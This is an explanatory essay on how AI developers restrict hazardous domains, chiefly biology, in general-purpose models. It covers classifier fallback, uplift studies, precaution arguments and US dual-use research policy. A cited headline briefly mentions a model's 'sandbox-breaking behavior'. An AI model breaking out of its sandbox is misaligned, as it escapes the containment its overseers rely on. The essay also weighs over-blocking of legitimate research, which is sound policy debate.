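# Restricting Hazardous Domains Within General-Purpose AI Models

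## What it means to restrict a domain instead of a model

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks, from writing software to explaining a blood test. Examples include Anthropic's Claude models and the GPT models that OpenAI offers through ChatGPT. A domain restriction limits such a model in one hazardous domain, meaning a field of knowledge or work in which misuse could cause mass harm, and leaves its other uses open. A user can still get help drafting a contract as usual, but a question about how to make a virus spread more easily gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Most domain restrictions address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

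Restricting a domain is difficult partly because a general-purpose model can become good at a dangerous task that nobody taught it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the June 2026 launch post for the two models, describes a test on adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, although Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

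### Dual use, uplift and precaution

Knowledge of this kind is dual use, meaning it can help or harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could ask about either procedure in the same words.

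Uplift is the help a model gives a person towards a harmful task beyond what other available sources give. The chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent, concerns a weapon, but anyone can look it up, so a model that supplies it gives almost no uplift. In May 2025, Anthropic named a request for this formula as one that its safeguards did not aim to stop. Weeks of advice on a laboratory procedure that keeps failing would give much more uplift.

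The size of the uplift therefore depends on the baseline and on who is using the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counted only the harm that AI adds beyond what attackers could do with the tools of 2023. At that time, Anthropic was concerned about people with a basic scientific or technical education. By June 2026 it was also worried about well-resourced actors, who presumably need a much better model to learn anything they don't already know.

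No developer has been able to calculate how likely such help is to lead to an attack. Anthropic conceded in the 2025 report that the danger was "not yet empirically established" and that no solid statistics could quantify it, but it restricted the model anyway. This is the precautionary principle in its simplest form, which is to act against a serious threat before the proof is complete. OpenAI took a similar position in a statement that appears in BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology*, saying it was not acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding on safeguards. In this form, the principle doesn't specify how much evidence is needed before acting, or how much the action may burden people who pose no threat.

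### Three ways to release one model

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is good at almost everything, including virology. The developer can release the model to everyone with no special limit in any field. It can withhold the model from everyone, or from all but a few chosen users. Or it can release the model to everyone but restrict virology.

Anthropic took the second course and then the third within a few months. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and more capable class of models, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. In June it released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the mechanism that distinguished the public release, known as fallback, which automatically reroutes higher-risk requests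 in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a lower-performing model. The existing partners received the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned a similar exemption for selected biologists.

Open release gives the dangerous capability to anyone who asks for it. Withholding the model removes its harmless uses along with the harmful ones; Anthropic estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Restricting a domain shifts the burden to people who work in that field. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, but that average includes every programmer and office worker who never mentions a virus, so it is a poor guide to virologists' experience.

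This kind of restriction works outside the model and leaves it unchanged. Anthropic can therefore offer one model under two names with different limits, and in August 2026 it could change the limit on biology by retraining the classifier, the smaller AI system that screens requests. The restriction works only while the developer controls the model's weights, the numerical parameters that store what the model has learned. Anthropic warned in 2025 that people who obtained the weights could use the model without its protections. A developer that publishes its weights cannot make anyone run a classifier alongside them, so it must choose between the first two options unless it can keep the dangerous ability out of the model during training.

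### Bans on a use and limits on a whole model

A ban on a use, such as a clause in the terms of service against designing weapons with the model, is a rule for users. The developer may close the accounts of people it catches breaking the rule, but the ban does not itself change the model's answers, as a domain restriction does. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation of Fable 5 that shows both. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, but the company also built in a limit on requests about developing frontier language models, because a written rule does least to deter the people most willing to break it. That reason applies even more clearly to people who want to make weapons.

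The ban does have one advantage, which is that it can depend on the user's purpose. Terms of service can forbid growing a pathogen for a weapon and permit growing it for a vaccine. A classifier that receives only the request can't directly detect the purpose, so a restriction tends to block the vaccine researcher too.

Restricting a whole model affects every use of it. Keeping Mythos Preview from the public was one such restriction. Rojas (2026) reported another in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The delay affects programmers and virologists equally.

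Some measures fall between these types. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic limited its newest model's gains during training in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures. Anthropic says that related abilities, such as general programming, did not suffer. The limit covers one domain, as a classifier's would, but it is built into the model, so Anthropic cannot simply switch it off for a customer it trusts.

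### Errors of the guard and errors of the rule

To protect its books, a library forbids food in its reading room and posts a guard at the door. The guard turns away a reader whose pencil tin looks like a lunchbox. This is a false positive, a harmless case that he flags. He misses the sandwich in another reader's coat pocket, which is a false negative, a harmful case that he lets through.

Both mistakes are the guard's, and a better guard would make fewer of them. But the rule also has faults that no guard can fix. It is over-inclusive because it covers things it has no reason to cover, such as a wrapped boiled sweet, which could hardly damage a book. It is also under-inclusive, since it omits leaking fountain pens, which could ruin a book and are the kind of thing the rule was meant to keep out.

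Developers of AI models generally use the term "false positive" both when a classifier misapplies its rule and blocks harmless content, and when it correctly applies a rule that is too broad. The remedies differ, though. When Fable 5 first appeared, a harmless question about a laboratory result could fall back to a weaker model because Anthropic had drawn the boundary around nearly all of biology. Even a classifier that followed its instructions perfectly would have blocked the question, so Anthropic began its later correction by rewriting the classifier's constitution, the written rules for which content to allow and which to flag.

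Anthropic deliberately blocks some content that is very likely harmless because it lies close to the restricted domain. It calls this content a safety margin. The reasoning is that a false positive gives somebody a weaker answer, while a false negative in biology might help to cause a catastrophe. How wide a margin this justifies depends on how many harmless requests fall inside it.

### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5.2

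Before May 2025, Anthropic protected against CBRN misuse mainly by training its models to refuse dangerous requests. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, calls for stronger safeguards when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons, or when the company cannot rule this out. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, but it adopted them anyway, partly to develop and test them before they became necessary. It kept open the option of removing them if the model turned out to fall short of the threshold.

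The restriction on Opus 4 was narrow. Anthropic assumed that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, and aimed its classifiers at such sustained help. It accepted weaker protection against threats that would need only a little guidance. It expected some false positives, and exempted some users after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate.

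Judging by its later assessment, Anthropic seems to have acted early. In September 2026, the company said that Opus 4 had not been capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The 2025 safeguards may still have been needed, because their threshold concerned people with only basic training.

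OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. It had announced on 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), that it was adding layers of safeguards as its models improved. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. A model counts as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and applied the label as a precaution. Press coverage tended to omit this qualification. Fortune (2025), for example, explained the label as meaning that the model can give novices such help.

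According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the agent performed much like OpenAI's earlier model o3 on tests of dangerous capabilities. But the commentary notes that with the label, OpenAI's claim that the product was safe depended for the first time on its safeguards, and no longer just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking, part of its GPT-5 system, as High in the same domain.

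When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it replaced the narrow restriction with a very wide one that left, in its later words, "almost all biology queries blocked". It said it no longer trusted the narrow approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. It also admitted choosing a crude restriction partly because that was quicker to build than a precise one, and it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. In August it narrowed the restriction to allow most ordinary questions about health and education, but kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design.

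Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same structure, in which a single model is open to all as Fable, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and available as Mythos to organisations that apply and pass verification. These were still the company's current models in early December. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Help Net Security reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% from the previous version in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. Both claims come from Anthropic, and the drop in blocks does not measure how many of the remaining ones affect harmless requests.

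## The argument for precaution by domain, premise by premise

When Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked and nearly everything else open, it relied on four claims. As premises, they read:

1. Most catastrophic misuse would fall in a few domains.
2. A developer can separate those domains from general use.
3. Restricting them costs much less than withholding the model.
4. The model adds danger that other sources do not.

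If all four premises hold, a developer should restrict the dangerous domains and release the rest. The premise about added danger rules out releasing the model without restrictions, which would be acceptable if the model added no danger. The premise about cost rules out withholding the model. The premises about concentration and separation explain how restricting only some domains could work. If catastrophe could come equally from any use, or if nobody could tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones, blocking biology would achieve little.

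### Concentration in a few domains

Developers single out biological and chemical weapons because of the scale of harm they can cause. A contagious pathogen can kill people its maker never came near, whereas a forged document harms a limited number of victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sets two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and closely resembles the threshold behind the safeguards on Opus 4, which was significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist.

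One of Anthropic's tests gives the concentration premise modest support. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned catastrophic biological scenarios with Mythos 5. All five settled on the same class of agent. This may mean that few routes to catastrophe exist, but it may also mean that the model steered all five teams the same way. Every plan had critical gaps under scrutiny.

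In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist objects that all technology is dual-use and sees no empirical argument that frontier models enable mass murder more than other technologies do. Anthropic's list of restricted topics has also grown. Fable 5's classifiers respond to cybersecurity, work that could speed up frontier AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

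The reply is that the premise concerns the worst harm a use could cause. A developer can grant that every technology has harmful uses and still think that very few of those uses could kill as many people as a pandemic. Some of the newer restrictions, such as those on distillation (a way of copying a model) and on faster AI development, have little to do with mass killing, and Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development are. Cybersecurity is the harder case because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The premise is most convincing for biology and chemistry.

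### Separating the domain from general use

Dual use makes the boundary around biology hard to draw, and even a perfect boundary would not cover all the help an attacker needs, because some of it isn't about biology. In Anthropic's scenario exercise, the teams reported the most uplift in delivery and dissemination and the least in acquisition and production. Expert testers also praised the model's support with procurement and secrecy, where a question, such as how to buy equipment discreetly, need not mention a virus.

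The restriction can still work if it denies attackers one step they can't complete another way. Someone who can't produce a biological agent gains nothing from a good plan for releasing it. This reply is convincing for attackers who need the model's help with the biology, but much less so for a group that already employs biologists and wants help with the other steps.

Anthropic has shown that it can separate everyday biology from research. When it retrained Fable 5's classifier in August 2026, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, and the company said the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic has not shown that it can separate a vaccine developer's virology from a weapon maker's, and it still blocks both. The argument for precaution still holds as long as society can do without the model's help with biology research.

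### Cost compared with withholding

Restricting a model by domain almost certainly deprives users of less than withholding it entirely. A virologist who cannot use Fable 5 for her research still gets an answer from Opus 5. She is no worse off than if Anthropic had withheld the model, while a programmer gains a better one.

Biology may account for far more of the model's value than of its traffic. Anthropic itself believes AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world lies in biology and medicine. The restriction may also last much longer than the delay it avoided, since Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research five months after the first release.

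The record favours Anthropic on delay. If the company had held the model back until its August revision, virologists would have gained nothing and everyone else would have waited two months.

Whether biologists lose much compared with open release is a separate question, and the anonymous biologist's essay supports two different answers. The biologist argues that slow experiments limit medical progress much more than a shortage of thinking does. If that is right, a cleverer model would speed up drug development only a little, and biologists would lose little if it were blocked. Weapon makers have to do experiments too, so by the same reasoning the model would also be less dangerous. Yet the biologist ends by writing that frontier models could save millions of lives through biology. Anyone who believes that should also take seriously the possibility that these models could help a weapons programme.

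### What the model adds

Much of the early evidence on uplift came from written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. A high score does not show that a beginner could use the model's advice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working without human guidance on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks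 used a non-pathogenic gene-therapy virus in place of a dangerous one.

The main endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains (P = 0.759). The trial's organisers noted in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

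The researchers therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect on beginners in mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter when the possible harm is a pandemic.

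One explanation for the low success rates is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. If this was the obstacle, better models might not help much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) points to a different cause. Working with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND, the three checked the notebooks and chat transcripts from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 participants in the model group as having requested the right DNA fragments. Many of them had asked for several fragments and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right fragments and method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

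Rodriguez and colleagues concede that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody has run one yet.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in weeks without supervision, though expert judgement takes years. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the participants without a model succeeded at growing cells, much better than the researchers had expected. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the full sequence in eight weeks, even though they already had the laboratory and materials.

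The effect looks much bigger on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were wrong even with models. None of the tasks took place in a laboratory.

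All these participants were beginners, but Anthropic built the wide block on Fable 5 mainly out of concern about well-resourced groups. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, has said that AI amplifies the existing expertise of such groups and does not remove the need for it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* relays her remarks from The Guardian. If she is right, a trial of undergraduates does not test the people who would gain most.

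Anthropic's evidence on skilled users is more striking but less rigorous. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it found it hard to say with full confidence whether the model passed that threshold. On a virology test with images, the model scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. For CB-2, Anthropic considered a defensive exercise the strongest piece of evidence. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

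Six teams is a small sample, and the 72.5 days are the graders' estimate, since Anthropic reported no teams working without the model. The company also could not check whether the designs would work. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 because the model rarely produced original ideas and tended to carry out plans even after identifying their flaws. But Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon.

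Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and again on Mythos 5.2 in November. The November exercise used different tasks. Graders estimated the time saved at 15 working days, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The gap between 15 and 72.5 suggests that such estimates depend heavily on the task. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the November verdict but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed the threshold. The anonymous biologist adds that outsiders cannot inspect most of Anthropic's biosecurity tests, and lists apparent errors in a biology benchmark that the company did release, including a question about a human organ that used data from a mouse.

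The wide block removes only what Fable adds beyond Opus 5, the fallback model. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities too, so its older and narrower classifiers presumably have to deal with amateurs seeking known weapons. The case for the wide block therefore rests mostly on the thin evidence about experts.

### Precaution when the evidence is thin

Governments have faced this problem longer than AI developers have. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes a dilemma in balancing the freedom of individuals and industry against the need to reduce risks to health and the environment. It was written for public decision-makers and does not bind Anthropic, but its criteria are a useful test. According to EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, a precautionary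 measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, take into account the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and remain open to review as new data arrive.

Restricting biology is more proportionate than withholding a whole model, if both give enough protection. By the same standard, a block on nearly all of biology is hard to defend once a narrower one would protect equally well. Anthropic's August revision therefore counts in the company's favour. Anthropic had originally chosen a crude block for the sake of speed, so that block needed an early review.

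The burden of proof is harder to settle. The anonymous biologist places it on whoever claims that a technology is unusually dangerous, and European practice is mostly the same. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, though authorities acting on the principle may, case by case, require the producer to prove that it isn't. With Fable 5, the producer alleges the danger, and the scientists hindered by the restrictions can't examine the evidence. Under another of the Commission's criteria, a measure should be able to assign responsibility for producing better evidence. Here that responsibility would fall to the developer, because nobody else can run most of the tests.

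The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions also carry risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A blocked request might have led to a treatment, and the harm to patients who go without it is as real as the harm from an attack. Sunstein still defended precautions against worst-case outcomes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), partly because people neglect the expected value of enormous but unlikely losses and partly because nobody can assign a probability in some cases.

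Domain restriction fits this narrower principle well, since it limits precaution to fields where catastrophe is possible. It fits worst when it blocks work that defends against catastrophe, such as research on a vaccine for a pandemic virus. In such cases, either allowing or blocking the work could lead to catastrophe, and the principle alone does not determine which risk to guard against.

### An invented example

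The figures in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. A model's general benefit is 100, and the expected harm it adds is H. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a very unlikely catastrophe can still make H large. Blocking the dangerous domain reduces the benefit by 3 and removes 80% of H.

Open release is then worth 100 − H, blocking the domain is worth 97 − 0.2H, and withholding the model is worth 0. Blocking is better than open release when H is above 3.75 and better than withholding when H is below 485.

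| Added expected harm (H) | Open release | Domain blocked | Model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 96.6 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 91 | 0 |
| 200 | −100 | 57 | 0 |
| 600 | −500 | −23 | 0 |

H represents the premise that the model adds danger. The 80% depends on both concentration, or how much of the harm lies in the domain, and separation, or how much of that harm the restriction stops. If 90% of the harm lay in biology, the restriction would have to stop about 89% of it to reach 80%. The 3 represents the premise about cost, but it also depends on separation, since a poorly drawn boundary blocks more harmless work. The 100 is what would be lost by withholding the model.

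With these numbers, very little evidence of danger is enough to justify blocking, because H has to reach only 3.75% of the general benefit. Blocking can also be justified with a poor classifier. At H = 30, it would do as well as open release even if it removed only 10% of the harm.

The result is much more sensitive to the 3 units of benefit lost to blocking. Suppose that biology research accounts for 30 of the 100 units of benefit, which is plausible for anyone who shares Anthropic's hopes for medicine, and that blocking loses all of it. At H = 30, blocking is worth 64 and open release 70. H would have to exceed 37.5 for blocking to be better than open release, and the developer would need much better evidence of uplift than anyone has yet produced.

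## Where a hazardous domain begins and ends

In the invented example, the case for blocking biology depended heavily on how much useful work the block also prevented. A developer can reduce that loss by defining the hazardous domain more narrowly, but must first decide what to base the definition on. The definition could use a topic such as virology, a list of dangerous agents, a type of experiment such as making a pathogen spread more easily, or the capability an answer would give the user, whatever the topic.

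### Topics, lists, experiments and capabilities

A topic is the easiest of these to recognise, because the subject of a request is usually clear even when the user hides its purpose. If a developer blocks all of virology, a weapon maker gains nothing by posing as a vaccine researcher. But real vaccine researchers also lose the model's help with virology, and the weapon maker can still ask about the parts of the project that aren't virology.

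A list of agents is more precise. Anyone can check a name against it, and work on unlisted organisms is unaffected. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns new weapons, and a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has thought of or made. Relying on a list alone also restricts a historian of smallpox as much as someone trying to grow the virus, since both mention the same name.

Defining the domain by type of experiment would cover an unlisted virus without restricting the historian. However, biologists often can't tell in advance what a change to a pathogen will do, so the rule has to specify how likely the dangerous result must be for an experiment to count. A rule against enhancement also misses many of the known weapons that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers, because someone can use a pathogen exactly as it occurs in nature.

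Defining a hazardous domain by capability comes closest to the purpose of restricting it, because this definition is based on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. OpenAI's "High" threshold, which concerns meaningful help to novices, is a definition of this kind. But it describes a model, so OpenAI can use it to determine when safeguards are necessary but not which requests to block. Uplift also varies with the user, so the same answer could fall inside the boundary for a beginner and outside it for a professor.

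In June 2025, OpenAI said that it trained its models to refuse requests that were explicitly harmful or would enable someone to make a biological weapon. For dual-use requests, such as those about virology experiments, immunology or genetic engineering, the models were to give high-level insights but no "actionable steps". OpenAI considered step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting laboratory work especially risky. The idea is that only experts can fill in the missing steps.

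This suits a developer worried mainly about novices. It works less well against a group that already employs biologists, which might gain most from a high-level insight. Such groups were Anthropic's main reason for the wide block on Fable 5. The two companies' methods also burden scientists differently. Under OpenAI's rule, a virologist gets a general answer from the best model. Anthropic passes her question to a weaker model, which may answer it in full if its own safeguards allow.

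OpenAI has since made the boundary depend partly on the user. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model so that its refusals can cover a broader range of dual-use risks for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could therefore get different answers to the same question about a virus.

### Anthropic's four categories

In August 2026, when it narrowed the restriction on Fable 5, Anthropic published a diagram that sorts biology content into four categories:

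- Clearly harmful content, which the classifier blocks.
- Dual-use content, which it also blocks, because the same answer could serve a treatment or a weapon.
- The safety margin of probably harmless content, which it blocks too.
- Clearly benign content, which it allows.

At launch, Anthropic set the classifier's boundary far towards the benign end of these adjacent categories. In August, it moved the boundary back towards the dual-use category. The rewritten constitution described permitted uses in detail, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. The new boundary left a narrower safety margin but did not eliminate it.

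The block on dual-use biology stayed in place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, gives virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples of areas where requests may go to Opus 5. Because these are only examples, and the block applies to "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries rather than all of them, a pharmacologist can't tell from the page whether a particular question will get through. Anthropic advises professionals not to rely on these models for biology research or drug development for now.

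The line between dual-use content and the safety margin affects how Anthropic counts its mistakes. In the August post, it defined a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on content outside its scope. Dual-use content is inside the scope, so a vaccine developer's virology question that falls back to Opus 5 does not count as a false positive. The help page describes biology as one of the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That may well be true even if the classifier often blocks harmless questions from virologists.

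A single scale from benign to harmful also combines how likely a request is to be malicious with how much damage it could do, and a request can rank high on one and low on the other. A question about poisoning a neighbour's dog is plainly malicious but threatens no catastrophe. Questions about a pandemic virus almost always come from harmless people, but the rare exception could do enormous damage. Anthropic justifies its caution in biology by the size of the possible harm, so its dual-use category presumably has to include much content that is almost always innocent.

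### What the US government counts as dangerous research

Governments had to define dangerous pathogen research long before chatbots became a concern. The United States has had a policy on such research since 2012, mainly to decide which federally funded experiments need extra review. The policy's definitions have changed a good deal in the past two years.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) set up two categories of research. Research fell into Category 1 only if it met three conditions. It had to involve a listed agent or toxin. Experts had to see a more than trivial likelihood of one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. The institution or the funding agency also had to judge that someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. The list included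 all agents in the highest of the four risk groups that American laboratories use and most in the second highest, with exceptions such as HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.

Category 2, which had no list, covered work that experts expected to produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. This is a pathogen that an experiment has made more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, so that it could threaten public health or national security. The category also covered extinct pathogens with pandemic potential, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

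This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* recounts that institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump ordered its revision or replacement on 5 May. The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger property. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that the term includes much research that isn't high risk, so the definition depends on the word "dangerous". Under the order, research is dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These outcomes closely resemble those in the 2024 policy, but the order applies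 them to any disease-causing agent or toxin.

The order called for a new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, keeps the seven outcomes with small changes and describes itself as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. It also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Research with a substantial risk of producing a listed outcome now counts as dangerous even if the scientists don't intend that outcome.

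| Definition | Agents covered | Outcomes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Listed agents and toxins | Nine | Review by the institution and funding agency |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or likely to gain it | Four | Further review by the federal department |
| 2025 order | Any disease-causing agent or toxin | Seven | Suspension of federal funding |
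| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seven | Ban on federal funding |

If a project might meet the 2026 definition, an independent board must first confirm that it doesn't. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions continue until that guidance and the board are in place.

By giving up the list, the government lost a way to exclude pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which the 2024 policy had deliberately left off its Category 1 list. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the new policy.

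The new US policy on high-risk life sciences research has a two-part test. The first part, a list of seven outcomes, is fairly clear. The second is whether the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", which might mean anything from a surge in hospital admissions to lost trade in a farm commodity. Two scientists who agree completely about what an experiment will do could therefore still disagree about whether the government bans it. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, nevertheless presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones.

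The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out to be too loose as well as too strict, according to the Chinese report, which may have his comment secondhand. Microbiologists have mostly complained that it is too strict. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

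An AI developer can't copy these definitions unchanged. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even using software to design a new biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent, but researchers would use a language model earlier, during design. An American laboratory could therefore design molecules on a computer without violating the policy, while Fable 5 would probably redirect the same request to Opus 5.

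### Captopril and live vaccines

The research that led to captopril, a blood pressure drug derived from snake venom, combined toxicology with drug design, so it falls within the topics that Fable 5 restricts. A list of agents would allow the research, because snake venom is not on the American list. The result is less certain under a definition by experiment. The 2026 policy covers toxins from living things, and isolating the most potent part of a venom might count as "enhancing the harmful consequences". The policy would probably not cover the project, but only because venom isn't contagious and so is unlikely to cause harm on the scale the policy requires.

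A definition by capability would separate two kinds of help in the captopril case. Explaining how scientists discovered the drug gives a poisoner almost nothing new, since the story is in textbooks. Helping to find a similar drug in another venom might give a poisoner something new, but a drug company would also pay for that help.

Live vaccines are a harder case. Under a topic restriction, growing the pathogen for one counts as virology or something close to it. A list would treat vaccines differently depending on the disease, since measles, for example, has a live vaccine but isn't on the list. Under a definition by experiment, growing a pathogen isn't in itself a forbidden outcome. The 2024 policy went further and placed vaccine production, including creating fast-growing strains, among the work typically outside Category 2, while asking scientists to watch for unexpected results.

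The 2026 policy has no such list of exceptions. It states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures against the risks. Some vaccine research could still be restricted. To find out whether a vaccine will work against a future strain, a researcher might want to make a strain that evades it, but disrupting the effectiveness of an immunisation is one of the seven outcomes. Such an experiment would be both vaccine development and dangerous research, and the government would have to decide which to treat it as.

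### A question about Ebola and a project in small steps

A student who asks how Ebola spreads is asking about virology and a pathogen in the highest risk group. A classifier that looked only for topics or names would block the question. The question falls outside the official definitions because the student isn't proposing an experiment and the answer, which health agencies publish to help people avoid infection, provides no dangerous capability. Anthropic's August revision should allow the question, since it was meant to permit learning about biology in an educational context. But Anthropic's classifier also checks files, search results and saved memory, so a virology paper attached by the student could trigger a block even though the question alone wouldn't.

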